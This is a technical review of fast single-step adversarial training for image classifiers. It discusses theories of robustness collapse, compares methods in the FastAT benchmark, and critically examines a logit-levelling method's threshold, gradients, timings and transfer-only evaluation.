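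N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues published in 2022, adds almost no training time. It draws the random starting noise from a range wider than the budget, takes the FGSM step from there and does not clip the result. With a budget of 8 and noise of up to 16, the noise could raise a colour value by 12 and the step could raise it by another 8, for a total change of 20. Such an image is not a valid adversarial example, but training only needs to make the network robust inside the budget, and the noise spreads the training points widely around each image. In Pan and Yao's comparison, N-FGSM took 1,941 seconds, 2% more than Fast training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.8%, against 48.0% for GradAlign, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of either method. For most purposes, there is therefore little reason to use GradAlign instead of N-FGSM.

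### Weight drift and backdoor-like triggers

Linearity describes what happens around each image. Two explanations from 2026 look instead at what changes in the network.

Pan retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved the current weights $w$ and their running average $\bar w$ every 100 batches. The average moves 0.05% of the way towards $w$ at each update. Robustness collapsed at epochs 19 to 21, depending on the random seed. Over the 100 batches of the collapse, the current weights' accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so by then the FGSM step was unrelated to the direction in which the network was vulnerable. The averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44–46% under PGD throughout.

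He then moved along the straight line from one set to the other,

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w - \bar w),$$

and computed fresh attacks at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path. For weights saved after the collapse, the accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its value along the same path. On this account, the weights wander in directions that the training loss hardly registers, so gradient descent has almost no tendency to bring them back. The average lags far enough behind to stay in the robust region.

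The remedy is to check accuracy under PGD on held-out images after each epoch and, if it has fallen more than 8 points below its best value, replace the current weights with the averaged weights. Pan combined this reset with a training loss that keeps the logits of clean and perturbed images close together. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. When the threshold was 10 points instead of 8, one run reset an epoch later, after the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and its accuracy under AutoAttack ended at 7.9% instead of 50.6%.

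The evidence for the reset is weaker than the headline result suggests. The reset fired in only one of the four runs, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. More seriously, the reset does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where Pan measured the drift. He attributes this to the drift having a persistent direction there, which eventually pulls the average along with it. This is plausible, but it means the theory's assumption of directionless drift fails for the network in which he observed the drift most closely. The finding that the training loss is nearly flat along the path does not depend on that assumption and seems more secure.

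Zhao and colleagues compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images, so that the network learns to respond to the pattern instead of the picture. FGSM uses the correct label to build each perturbation, so the perturbation could reveal the label. The network would then learn to identify the class from the perturbation, which would explain how it can score well on FGSM examples with no real robustness. At the end of their Fast training runs at 16/255, accuracy was 80.8% on clean images, 76.6% under FGSM and zero under PGD.

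To test the idea, they added a penalty that pushes each perturbation away from the running average for its class, so that no common pattern can form. With this penalty, robustness did not collapse, and the final accuracy under 10-step PGD was 34.0%. One epoch of training on clean images after a collapse also restored robustness, as it often does for real backdoors, but the collapse tended to return. The collapsed networks also had unusually large weights in some layers. Penalising those outliers kept all three runs stable, with 36.2% accuracy under PGD. An ordinary penalty on the size of all weights did not keep all three runs stable.

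One of their own results fits the comparison poorly. A trigger that reveals the class ought to differ between classes, but the perturbation directions of different classes overlapped almost completely in collapsed networks and were easier to tell apart in healthy ones. Zhao and colleagues answer that the class-specific pattern is weak and makes up only a small part of the perturbation. That may be right, but the penalty's success also fits a simpler explanation, that it helps by making the perturbations more varied. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) reaches a similar but less specific conclusion, that a collapsed network relies on "pseudo-robust shortcuts". Perturbing the weights during training disrupts these shortcuts and prevents the collapse.

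Researchers agree more on which images matter most. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class and doubled the perturbation budget for one group at a time. The network tolerated larger perturbations of high-confidence images, but larger perturbations of low-confidence images, most of which were already misclassified, set off the collapse. When they used 32 groups instead, halving the budget for the least confident group raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.5 points. Similarly, Pan found that images with the smallest logit margins lost their robustness first during the collapse. A separately trained network lost robustness on the images in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

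### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on fast training tend to use different networks, schedules and amounts of data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Pan and Yao therefore reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase. They trained each for 100 epochs with three seeds and without extra data, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a close variant of it on Tiny ImageNet. All methods used the same label smoothing, which spreads part of each label over the other classes. Pan and Yao also helped develop some of the methods, including LIET, which tries to prevent the collapse by removing label information during training. They have released their code and results.

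The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation over the three seeds after the AutoAttack figures. Times are in seconds.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | Time | Tiny ImageNet clean | Tiny ImageNet AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 51.37 | 17.04 ± 0.08 | 28,575 |
| PGD, weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 48.07 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 28,573 |
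| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 26.63 | 10.20 ± 0.44 | 15,309 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 44.80 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 11,463 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54 | 48.64 ± 0.38 | 1,824 | 43.63 | 18.74 ± 0.11 | 10,000 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 45.43 | 17.87 ± 0.19 | 35,944 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 47.50 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 8,163 |
| Free | 75.20 | 44.34 ± 0.17 | 1,979 | 36.06 | 13.51 ± 0.12 | 8,293 |
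| Fast (FGSM-RS) | 77.66 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 43.91 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 8,129 |
| SSAT | 84.80 | 38.33 ± 1.55 | 2,121 | 59.82 | 11.94 ± 0.12 | 9,459 |
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 1,996 | 39.99 | 14.87 ± 3.77 | 8,109 |

NuAT penalises differences between the logits of clean and perturbed images across each batch as a whole. FGSM-RS-CS is Fast training with a penalty that, according to You and Lee, makes the loss converge more steadily.

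Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. This is true of plain PGD, but PGD with weight averaging is the fairer comparison because, they say, the fast methods also use averaging. Averaging alone improves PGD by 6 points on CIFAR-10. LIET comes within half a point of this stronger version in 37% of the training time, and FGSM-RS-CS comes within two points in 26%. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET matches it in 40% of the training time, as its lead of 0.11 points is within the variation between seeds.

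The choice of attack affects the ranking. Under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, LIET beats PGD training with weight averaging by 56.0% to 54.2%, but under AutoAttack the order reverses. The training recipe also matters. *Mitigating Error Amplification* compared methods using 110 epochs and a different learning-rate schedule, and Fast training did not collapse. Fast training, Free training, GradAlign and N-FGSM all scored between 42.8% and 44.5% under AutoAttack in that comparison. N-FGSM scores 3 points higher in the benchmark, a difference about as large as the gaps between many of the methods.

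Variation between seeds shows which methods still risk collapse. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation is 0.15 points for LIET and 5.33 for Fast training. ELLE, which is related to GradAlign but needs less compute, is the extreme case, with an average of 32.5% under AutoAttack and a standard deviation of 25.3. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. ELLE's average under 50-step PGD is still 47.2%, so PGD probably missed most of the failure. Some methods are stable on one dataset and fail on another. NuAT has one of the best scores on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is barely half that of LIET. N-AAER, which suppresses training examples whose perturbation fails to increase the loss, has a standard deviation of 0.18 on CIFAR-10 and 11.65 on Tiny ImageNet, where its mean accuracy is 8.7%.

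These figures probably understate the danger of a collapse, because Pan and Yao keep the version of the network from each run that did best under PGD on held-out images, which amounts to early stopping. Pan found that plain FGSM training collapses around epoch 20 under the same protocol. The 37.3% score for FGSM therefore probably comes from a network early in the run, with most of the remaining 80 epochs wasted.

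On Tiny ImageNet, the methods with the highest clean accuracy are among the least robust. SSAT reaches 59.8% on clean images and 11.9% under AutoAttack, while LIET reaches 44.8% and 19.9%. Low clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness, however, and Free training and NuAT are poor on both measures. LIET also trades some clean accuracy for robustness. It is 1.7 points below PGD with weight averaging on clean CIFAR-10 images, 3.3 points below on Tiny ImageNet and 7.2 points below on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from stored earlier perturbations, almost avoids this loss, with 47.9% clean and 19.6% robust accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. But storing the perturbations raises its memory use to 18.6 GB, four times that of LIET.

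Pan's reset method has since raised the best result among fast methods slightly, to 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 20.47% on Tiny ImageNet. It is slower than the other leading fast methods because it also needs the logits of the clean images. A CIFAR-10 run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about 2 hours for PGD training. The reset was never triggered on Tiny ImageNet, so the gain there comes from the loss function.

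The benchmark includes neither Qian and colleagues' logit method nor SLAT, a single-step method that perturbs hidden layers as well as the input, so nobody has compared them with these rivals under the same conditions. Plain FGSM training took 1,996 seconds on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, and the attack accounts for at most about 40% of that by the finer count of computation. A latent method that removed the attack entirely would save at most about 800 seconds, and it would have to reach nearly 50% accuracy under AutoAttack to be as robust as LIET.

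## How perturbing the logits replaces the attack step

Qian and colleagues' method runs the forward pass on the unaltered image, as in ordinary training. If the two highest logits are close together, the method sets both to their average, as if the image lay on the boundary between two classes, and computes the loss from the altered logits. Qian and colleagues call the altered logit vector an endogenous adversarial example (EAE). The method uses an attack only before training, on a separate model, to decide which logits count as close.

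### Seed examples and the threshold

An attack with a small budget cannot succeed on an image far from every decision boundary, so levelling that image's logits would simulate a successful attack where none is possible. Qian and colleagues therefore look for images that a network classifies correctly but that a given attack can turn adversarial within ε, which they call seed examples.

Qian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 15 epochs, then attacked it with FGSM at ε = 0.01, about 2.6 steps on the 0–255 scale. The images on which the attack succeeded, called seed examples, had a mean logit margin of 3.63, compared with 11.85 for the other images. The seed examples' mean margin becomes the threshold γ. During training, the method equalizes the top two logits of any image whose margin is below γ. The same procedure with AlexNet on a 30-class subset of ImageNet gave a mean seed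 margin of 1.86 at ε = 0.002, and the training runs used γ = 2.0. As a rule of thumb, Qian and colleagues recommend a γ between 2 and 4 for any dataset.

These are their CIFAR-10 figures for five budgets. The last column follows from the others, given that each row covers 9,182 images.

| ε | Seed examples | Mean margin, seed examples | Mean margin, other images | Mean margin, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
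| 0.01 | 2,299 | 3.63 | 11.85 | 9.79 |
| 0.02 | 3,949 | 4.68 | 12.36 | 9.06 |
| 0.03 | 5,051 | 5.26 | 12.82 | 8.66 |
| 0.04 | 5,839 | 5.66 | 13.21 | 8.41 |
| 0.05 | 6,441 | 5.98 | 13.50 | 8.22 |

The last column should be constant, because the margin of an unaltered image doesn't depend on the budget of a later attack. It is 8.33 for all four budgets on the ImageNet subset. The CIFAR-10 figures vary, so at least some of them must be wrong or measure something else, and 3.63 may be one of them.

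Setting the threshold at the mean is also odd. Qian and colleagues describe the margins of the seed examples as Gaussian, so about half should be above the mean, yet they expect the rule to find most of the seed examples. A higher threshold would catch more of them, but also more images that the attack cannot make the network misclassify. The figures also come from test images, while γ is applied to training images, on which a network's margins are usually larger.

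Calibration takes fifteen epochs of ordinary training, which use nearly four times as many pass pairs as the four epochs of EAE training that follow. However, one calibration can serve many training runs.

### Levelling the top two logits

Let $z_y$ be the logit of the correct class, which is assumed to be the highest, and $z_s$ the second highest. Qian and colleagues look for the smallest change Δ to the logits, measured by its L2 norm, that makes the network choose another class. The smallest such change switches the prediction to the class with the second-highest logit. Changing any third logit would only add to the norm, so only $\Delta_y$ and $\Delta_s$ need to be nonzero.

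A real misclassification requires $z_y + \Delta_y < z_s + \Delta_s$. No smallest change satisfies this strict inequality, since one can always go a little closer to a tie. Qian and colleagues therefore allow the tie itself:

$$\min_{\Delta_y,\,\Delta_s} \; \Delta_y^2 + \Delta_s^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_y + \Delta_y \le z_s + \Delta_s$$

The Lagrangian adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

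$$\Delta_y^2 + \Delta_s^2 + \lambda\,(\Delta_y - \Delta_s + z_y - z_s)$$

Setting its derivatives to zero gives $\Delta_y = -\lambda/2$ and $\Delta_s = \lambda/2$. If λ were zero, nothing would change and the correct class would stay ahead, which violates the constraint. So λ is positive and the constraint holds with equality, which means $\lambda = z_y - z_s$. The solution is

$$\Delta_y = -\frac{z_y - z_s}{2}, \qquad \Delta_s = +\frac{z_y - z_s}{2}$$

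Both logits move to their midpoint. No gradient is needed to calculate this, only the two highest logits.

For example, suppose an image has logits (5, 2, −1) and the first class is correct. Its margin of 3 is below 3.63, so the program subtracts 1.5 from the first logit and adds 1.5 to the second, giving (3.5, 3.5, −1). The probability of the correct class falls from 0.950 to 0.497, and the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.70. Lowering the first logit by 3 and leaving the second alone would also produce a tie, but the squared changes would sum to 9 instead of 4.5.

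The levelled vector does not meet the formal definition of an EAE, which requires that the altered logits give a wrong class and that some image produces them. The levelled logits are only tied, so they do not yet give a wrong class, and the program never searches for such an image. Qian and colleagues explicitly accept the first gap, and they offer a theorem about manifolds to support the claim that the image exists.

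### Whether gradients pass through the change

Δ depends on the logits, which depend on the weights. The backward pass can either treat Δ as a constant or differentiate through it, and the two choices train the network very differently.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability of that class, with 1 subtracted if the class is correct. The table applies this to the worked example. Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient.

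| Gradient on the logit of | Class 1 (correct) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.050 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Levelled, Δ held constant | −0.503 | 0.497 | 0.006 |
| Levelled, gradients through Δ | −0.003 | −0.003 | 0.006 |

With Δ held constant, the push that raises the correct logit and lowers its rival becomes about ten times as strong. If gradients flow through Δ, that push disappears, because both levelled logits equal $(z_y + z_s)/2$ and the loss no longer depends on the margin. Training then raises the top two logits together and lowers the third. With only two classes, the loss would always be log 2, so the image would contribute nothing to training.

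The pseudocode computes the levelled logits, then the loss, then its gradient with respect to the weights, but does not specify how to treat Δ. Qian and colleagues name no released code that would settle the question. They used PyTorch, a library that differentiates through every calculation unless told not to, so someone who transcribed the pseudocode literally could easily remove the push by accident.

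They probably meant Δ to be treated as a constant. They explain the method as adjusting the boundary between the top two classes, which requires a gradient on the margin. A network trained from scratch also starts with nearly equal logits, so almost every image is below the threshold. If gradients flowed through Δ, the loss on these images would not directly train the network to rank the correct class above its closest rival.

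### Levelling as a change of weights

When Δ is constant, levelling affects training only by changing the gradient on the logits. The rest of the backward pass is the same as in ordinary training on the unaltered image, and it is linear in that gradient. Multiplying the logit gradient by ten therefore multiplies the image's whole contribution to the weight update by ten, which is equivalent to giving the image ten times the weight in the loss.

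With two classes the equivalence is exact. Let $m$ be the correct logit minus the other one, negative if the network is wrong. The push on the margin is $1/(1+e^m)$ in ordinary training and exactly 1/2 after levelling, so the image's effective weight is

$$w(m) = \frac{1 + e^m}{2} \quad \text{if } |m| < \gamma, \qquad w(m) = 1 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

With γ = 3.63 the weights are as follows.

| Margin $m$ | Push in ordinary training | Push with levelling | Effective weight |
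|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 1 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 10.5 |
| 3.6 | 0.027 | 0.500 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 1 |

With more than two classes, the factor differs somewhat between logits. In the worked example it is 10.1 for the correct class, 10.5 for the runner-up and 2.3 for the third class, whose gradient is tiny anyway. A single weight of about ten is a good approximation as long as the top two classes hold nearly all the probability.

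The method gives correctly classified images below the threshold more weight than those above it. An image exactly on the boundary gets the same push as in ordinary training. The largest increase goes to images just under the threshold, which ordinary training would push very little. The push is steady up to γ, where it drops abruptly from 0.5 to 0.026. This resembles the hinge loss of support-vector machines, a much older kind of classifier, which pushes each example until it reaches a chosen margin and then stops.

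The row for a margin of −3 shows what happens when the network is wrong. The derivation assumes that the highest logit belongs to the correct class, and the definition of a seed example requires it, but the pseudocode takes the largest logit as $z_y$ without checking. Suppose the logits are (2, 5, −1) and the first class is correct. Levelling again gives (3.5, 3.5, −1), but now it helps the network by raising the correct logit and lowering the highest wrong one. The loss drops from 3.05 to 0.70, and the push towards the correct answer is roughly halved. If the correct class is third or lower, levelling also reduces the loss, though usually only slightly.

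*Data Optimization in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey of methods that alter training data, calls a perturbation positive if it raises the loss and negative if it lowers it. Adversarial training uses only positive perturbations, while Qian and colleagues' pseudocode produces both kinds. The pseudocode reduces the weight of examples that the network narrowly misclassifies, even though these may deserve more training. Comparing the top class with the label before levelling would fix this with almost no extra computation, since the label is already needed for the loss.

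### Logit perturbation as a change of loss

Other methods perturb logits for purposes other than robustness. *Class-Level Logit Perturbation* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2022) describes several of them as adding a vector to the logits during training, which changes the loss. One of these, logit adjustment, is meant for datasets in which some classes are rare. It adds a multiple of the logarithm of each class's frequency to that class's logit. If the multiple is 1 and one class is 100 times rarer than another, the adjustment reduces the rare class's margin over the common one by 4.6. The network has to learn a larger margin to compensate, and the rare class keeps that larger margin at test time, when the adjustment is removed.

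Li and colleagues conjecture from such cases that, in general, raising the loss of a class improves the network's performance on it relative to the other classes, and lowering the loss does the opposite. They tested this with LPL, which learns one perturbation per class. On datasets with classes of equal size, LPL raises the loss for classes on which the network's average confidence is below the mean and lowers it for the rest. Finding the perturbation takes several small gradient steps, but each needs only the gradient on the logits, which is the predicted probabilities minus the label. The search requires no extra pass through the network, as in Qian and colleagues' method.

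LPL's perturbations are much smaller on such datasets. The largest bound Li and colleagues tried on them was 0.4, which would raise the loss in the worked example from 0.05 to roughly 0.1, whereas levelling raises it to 0.70. LPL reduced the error of a 110-layer ResNet on unaltered images from 6.76% to 5.72% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.67% to 25.87% on CIFAR-100. These results show that perturbing logits can improve clean accuracy, but they don't measure robustness, because Li and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks.

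Their theory models two classes whose examples form round clouds on either side of a decision boundary, with one class twice as common as the other. With the settings from one of their plots and equal perturbation bounds for both classes, their formulas give an error of 12.7% for the rare class and 4.6% for the common one. Tripling the bound for the rare class moves the boundary away from it, and the errors become 10.6% and 5.7%. This shifts errors from the rare class to the common one but hardly changes the total error.

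If both classes are equally common, equally spread out and have the same bound, the formula puts the boundary in the middle, whatever the bound's size. Qian and colleagues' setting is closer to this case, since CIFAR-10 has classes of equal size and their method uses one threshold for all of them. The comparison is loose, because the theory uses one perturbation per class, while levelling depends on the individual image. Still, the theory gives no reason to expect levelling to move the boundary in a useful direction.

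Later work also links perturbed logits to weighted examples. In *Gradient Perturbation*, Hua Li (2026), who was not on the 2022 team, changes the logit gradient directly, making it larger for classes that need more training and smaller for classes at risk of overfitting. He treats LPL as a special case, but derives the connection only to first order, for small perturbations. Levelling is too large a change for that approximation, which gives a gradient of −0.19 on the correct logit in the worked example, while the true value is −0.50. The weighting interpretation doesn't rely on the approximation, because it uses the exact gradient at the levelled logits. Li also suggests that a larger gradient acts like additional training data, but states that this is a conjecture.

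A companion preprint, *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026), extends class-level perturbation to the hidden layers, with the logits as the final case. Perturbing the logits directly can already produce any vector of logits within the perturbation's bound, so Li is wrong to argue that perturbing the layer just before them can produce a wider range of logit changes. Perturbing earlier layers does differ, because the same change there can affect the logits of different images in different ways.

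### A fixed threshold on a moving scale

γ comes from one finished network and then stays fixed while another network learns. Whether a margin of 3.63 is small depends on the scale of the logits. If the margin changes roughly linearly within the budget, FGSM can turn an image when

$$z_y - z_s < \varepsilon \,\lVert \nabla_x (z_y - z_s) \rVert_1$$

Doubling every logit doubles both sides of the comparison, so the same images remain seed examples. Their margins also double, so the threshold should double too.

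Qian and colleagues' observations suggest that the network in training had much smaller margins than the one used to set the threshold γ. In their calibration figures for CIFAR-10, the mean margin over all images is between 8.2 and 9.8, but when they varied γ during training, a threshold of 6 already covered almost every image. At ε = 0.01, only a quarter of the calibration images were seed examples, but γ = 3.63 probably selected a far larger share in training.

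The error can also go the other way. Networks trained with cross-entropy tend to increase their logits over time, because this lowers the loss on images they already classify correctly. If the logits in the worked example grow by half, to (7.5, 3, −1.5), the margin becomes 4.5 and the program stops levelling them. The loss for that image drops from 0.70 to about 0.01, even though the network makes the same decisions and an adversary needs the same change in the pixels to alter them.

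A threshold on a ratio would avoid this. Dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, as one of the AutoAttack losses does, gives 0.5 for the worked example both before and after the logits grow. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) instead compares each image's margin with the current average for its class. This is one of ten measurements that a small additional network uses to set the image's perturbation. The average changes during training, so the comparison adapts, unlike a fixed threshold. Another option is to keep Qian and colleagues' rule but recompute γ after every epoch by running FGSM on the current network. Attacking a sample of 1,000 training images would add about 2% to the pass pairs of a CIFAR-10 epoch.

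## What the logit method achieved on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Qian and colleagues claim that training on levelled logits is much faster than other adversarial training, reduces clean accuracy less, and makes networks more robust. The method probably is faster and probably does reduce clean accuracy less, but the reported sizes of these advantages are unreliable. The experiments do not establish that it makes networks more robust, because they use only transfer attacks.

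### The training runs

The CIFAR-10 runs trained ResNet-18 for four epochs. The ImageNet runs trained AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, for 15 epochs on 100 classes with 1,350 images each, about a tenth of the full dataset. The learning rate rose from zero to a peak and fell again, with a peak of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet. All runs used PyTorch on a server with four 2080 Ti GPUs. These were the settings for each method:

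| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| EAE | γ = 3.63 | γ = 2.0 |
| FGSM | ε = 16/255 | ε = 0.01 |
| Fast | ε = 16/255, step 20/255 | ε = 0.01, step 3/255 |
| PGD | ε = 16/255, 7 steps of 8/255 | ε = 0.01, 4 steps of 1/255 |

The abstract also claims an advantage over Free training, but the experiments include no Free run.

The logit method's thresholds correspond to smaller attack budgets than the baselines were trained with. The CIFAR-10 threshold comes from an attack with ε = 0.01, while the baselines trained at 16/255, which is over six times as large and twice the usual budget. The ImageNet threshold corresponds to roughly ε = 0.002, a fifth of the baselines' budget. Training at a larger budget usually lowers clean accuracy, so the mismatch favours the logit method in comparisons of clean accuracy.

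A perturbation budget of 16/255 is also risky for single-step training. Zhao and colleagues' Fast runs at that budget ended with zero accuracy under PGD, though they used a longer training schedule. If the FGSM or Fast baseline also lost its robustness to PGD here, a transfer test could easily have failed to detect it.

### Training times

The next table compares the reported times with the simple and finer counts of computation. Each ratio is relative to EAE training on the same dataset.

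| Dataset and method | Time | Measured ratio | Simple count | Finer count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, EAE | 2.86 min | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 7.63 min | 2.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Fast | 7.73 min | 2.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD (K = 7) | 17.37 min | 6.1 | 8 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet, EAE | 4.25 h | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 12.54 h | 3.0 | 2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, Fast | 15.59 h | 3.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
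| ImageNet, PGD (K = 4) | 53.45 h | 12.6 | 5 | 3.7 |

Skipping a single attack step can save at most half of the pass pairs, yet EAE training took 63% less time than FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and 66% less on ImageNet. Compared with PGD training on ImageNet it took 92% less, where the limit is 80%. Only the PGD result on CIFAR-10, a saving of 84%, is within the limit of 87.5%. (The introduction to one version of the paper puts EAE's time at about a third of PGD's. By the table it is about a sixth on CIFAR-10 and a thirteenth on ImageNet.)

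On CIFAR-10, PGD training used six more attack steps per batch than FGSM training and took 9.74 minutes longer, so each step added about 1.62 minutes. Without its single attack step, FGSM training would have taken about 6.0 minutes. EAE training, which has no attack step, took 2.86 minutes. The missing step therefore explains only about a third of the 4.77 minutes that EAE training saved over FGSM training. The rest must come from some other difference between the runs, perhaps in the code or the numerical precision.

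The same estimate fails on ImageNet. PGD training used three more attack steps than FGSM training and took 40.9 hours longer, or 13.6 hours per extra step. But the whole FGSM run, with one attack step and one training step per batch, took only 12.5 hours. Fast training was also three hours slower than FGSM training, although both need the same number of passes and the random start takes almost no time.

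The attack steps on ImageNet were also much slower than their arithmetic would explain. The standard AlexNet needs about 0.7 billion multiplications for a forward pass on one image, not much more than the 0.56 billion that ResNet-18 needs on a CIFAR-10 image, so an attack step should take about as long per image in both experiments. By the estimates above, it took half a millisecond on CIFAR-10 and at least 24 milliseconds on ImageNet, about 50 times as long. The cause might be attacking the images one at a time instead of in batches, or other jobs running on the server, but both are guesses. Either way, the factor of 12.6 is a poor estimate of what the method saves, and the pass count is a better guide for anyone deciding whether to use it.

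Qian and colleagues do not clearly state whether their times include finding the threshold, which required training a separate network for 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. If those epochs ran at the speed of EAE training, they added about 10.7 minutes on CIFAR-10, for a total of 13.6 minutes. That is longer than FGSM or Fast training but shorter than PGD training. On ImageNet the total would be 9.9 hours, still the lowest of the four. Anyone who picks a threshold from the recommended range can skip this step.

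Training time also depends on γ. On CIFAR-10 it rises steeply until γ reaches about 6 and then hardly changes, while on ImageNet it plateaus above 15. Qian and colleagues attribute the plateau to nearly every image being levelled by then. This doesn't explain why such a simple operation takes noticeable time.

The likely reason is that their pseudocode checks and alters the images one by one. If the program did the same, each levelled image would need several small GPU operations. Assuming these take 0.3 milliseconds in total per image, levelling 50,000 images in each of four epochs would take a minute, a third of the reported CIFAR-10 time. Handling a whole batch in one operation would remove nearly all of that time. The logit method could then be somewhat faster than reported, which would leave even more of its lead over FGSM training unexplained.

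### Accuracy on unaltered images

On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the EAE network was less accurate than an ordinarily trained network but 7.21 to 14.68 percentage points more accurate than the three other adversarially trained networks. On ImageNet, it was 8.31 to 11.47 points more accurate than the other three, and Qian and colleagues report no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary training.

Qian and colleagues measured these accuracies only on images that a separate network, used to generate the transfer attacks, classifies correctly, whereas clean accuracy is usually measured on all test images. Images that one network classifies correctly tend to be easy for any network. Suppose the separate network classifies 85% of all test images correctly, the network under test classifies 80% correctly, and both are right on 77%. The network under test then scores 77/85, or 91%, instead of 80%.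 This selection affects all the networks compared, so it doesn't necessarily change their ranking, but the scores can't be compared with results from other papers.

The mismatch in budgets could account for much of the lead on CIFAR-10. Qian and colleagues' method gives a threshold of 5.98 for a budget of 0.05, and would give a higher one for the baselines' budget of 0.063. Clean accuracy fell as the threshold γ rose, and the best and worst thresholds differed by about 5.9 points. Matching the threshold to the baselines' budget could therefore lower clean accuracy by up to 5.9 points, most of the 7.21-point lead over the nearest baseline. The short schedule probably added to the lead too. Perturbed images are harder to fit than unaltered ones, so networks trained on them are likely to be further from their best accuracy after four epochs.

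On ImageNet, according to the paper, the adversarially trained networks were AlexNets, while the ordinarily trained network they were compared with was a ResNet-18. This may be a mistake in the text. If it is accurate, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the architecture. It would also be surprising for an AlexNet to keep up with a ResNet-18, which is normally much more accurate on ImageNet.

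Qian and colleagues attribute the small loss of clean accuracy to their levelled examples lying on the decision boundary, so that training moves the boundary only slightly. They argue that PGD examples can lie far beyond it, and that correcting them moves the boundary so much that the network misclassifies some unaltered images. A simpler explanation is that levelling only reweights unaltered images, so the network never has to fit a perturbed one. Such a network would probably keep most of its clean accuracy whether or not it became robust.

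### Accuracy on transferred perturbations

Qian and colleagues tested each network's robustness on perturbed images generated using a separate, ordinarily trained network. This source network was a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They used five attacks: FGSM, PGD, BIM (repeated small FGSM steps), R-FGSM (FGSM after a small random step) and the single-step attack from Fast training. On CIFAR-10, BIM and PGD had a budget of 12/255 and steps of 4/255. On ImageNet, the budgets were 2/255 for BIM and 4/255 for PGD. None of the tests used white-box attacks or AutoAttack.

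The logit method did best on CIFAR-10, where the EAE network was 11 to 39 points more accurate on perturbed images than the ordinarily trained network. Levelling therefore seems to make the network less vulnerable to perturbations made on VGG-16. But it may only have moved the network's weak directions away from VGG-16's, in which case an attack on the network itself could succeed as easily as before.

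Even in a transfer test on CIFAR-10, the EAE network resisted larger perturbations less well than the three networks trained with conventional adversarial methods. Its accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points as the perturbation budget grew, while theirs hardly changed. (The source's wording is ambiguous, and could also mean that the EAE network was 2 to 15 points less accurate than the others.) A fall of 15 points would be enough to cancel its lead on unaltered images.

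On ImageNet, by contrast, the EAE network was about 7 to 10 points more accurate on perturbed images than the other adversarially trained networks, and Qian and colleagues conclude that it was the most robust. However, it was already 8.31 to 11.47 points more accurate on unaltered images. The attacks did not widen this gap, so its higher accuracy on perturbed images is not evidence of greater robustness.

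The three baselines also did worse on the perturbed ImageNet images than the ordinarily trained network, and PGD training did worst. Many white-box tests have found that adversarial training makes networks more robust, so the transferred perturbations were probably too weak to separate the networks by robustness. Perturbations made on an ordinary network barely affected Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained one. If the same happened here, the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy, which is lower with PGD training.

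### What changing the threshold does

If levelling makes a network robust, raising the threshold should usually make it more robust, because more images are levelled. Qian and colleagues tested this with FGSM examples made on the networks they had used for calibration, which have the same architectures as the networks under test. The perturbation budgets were 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and 0.007 on ImageNet.

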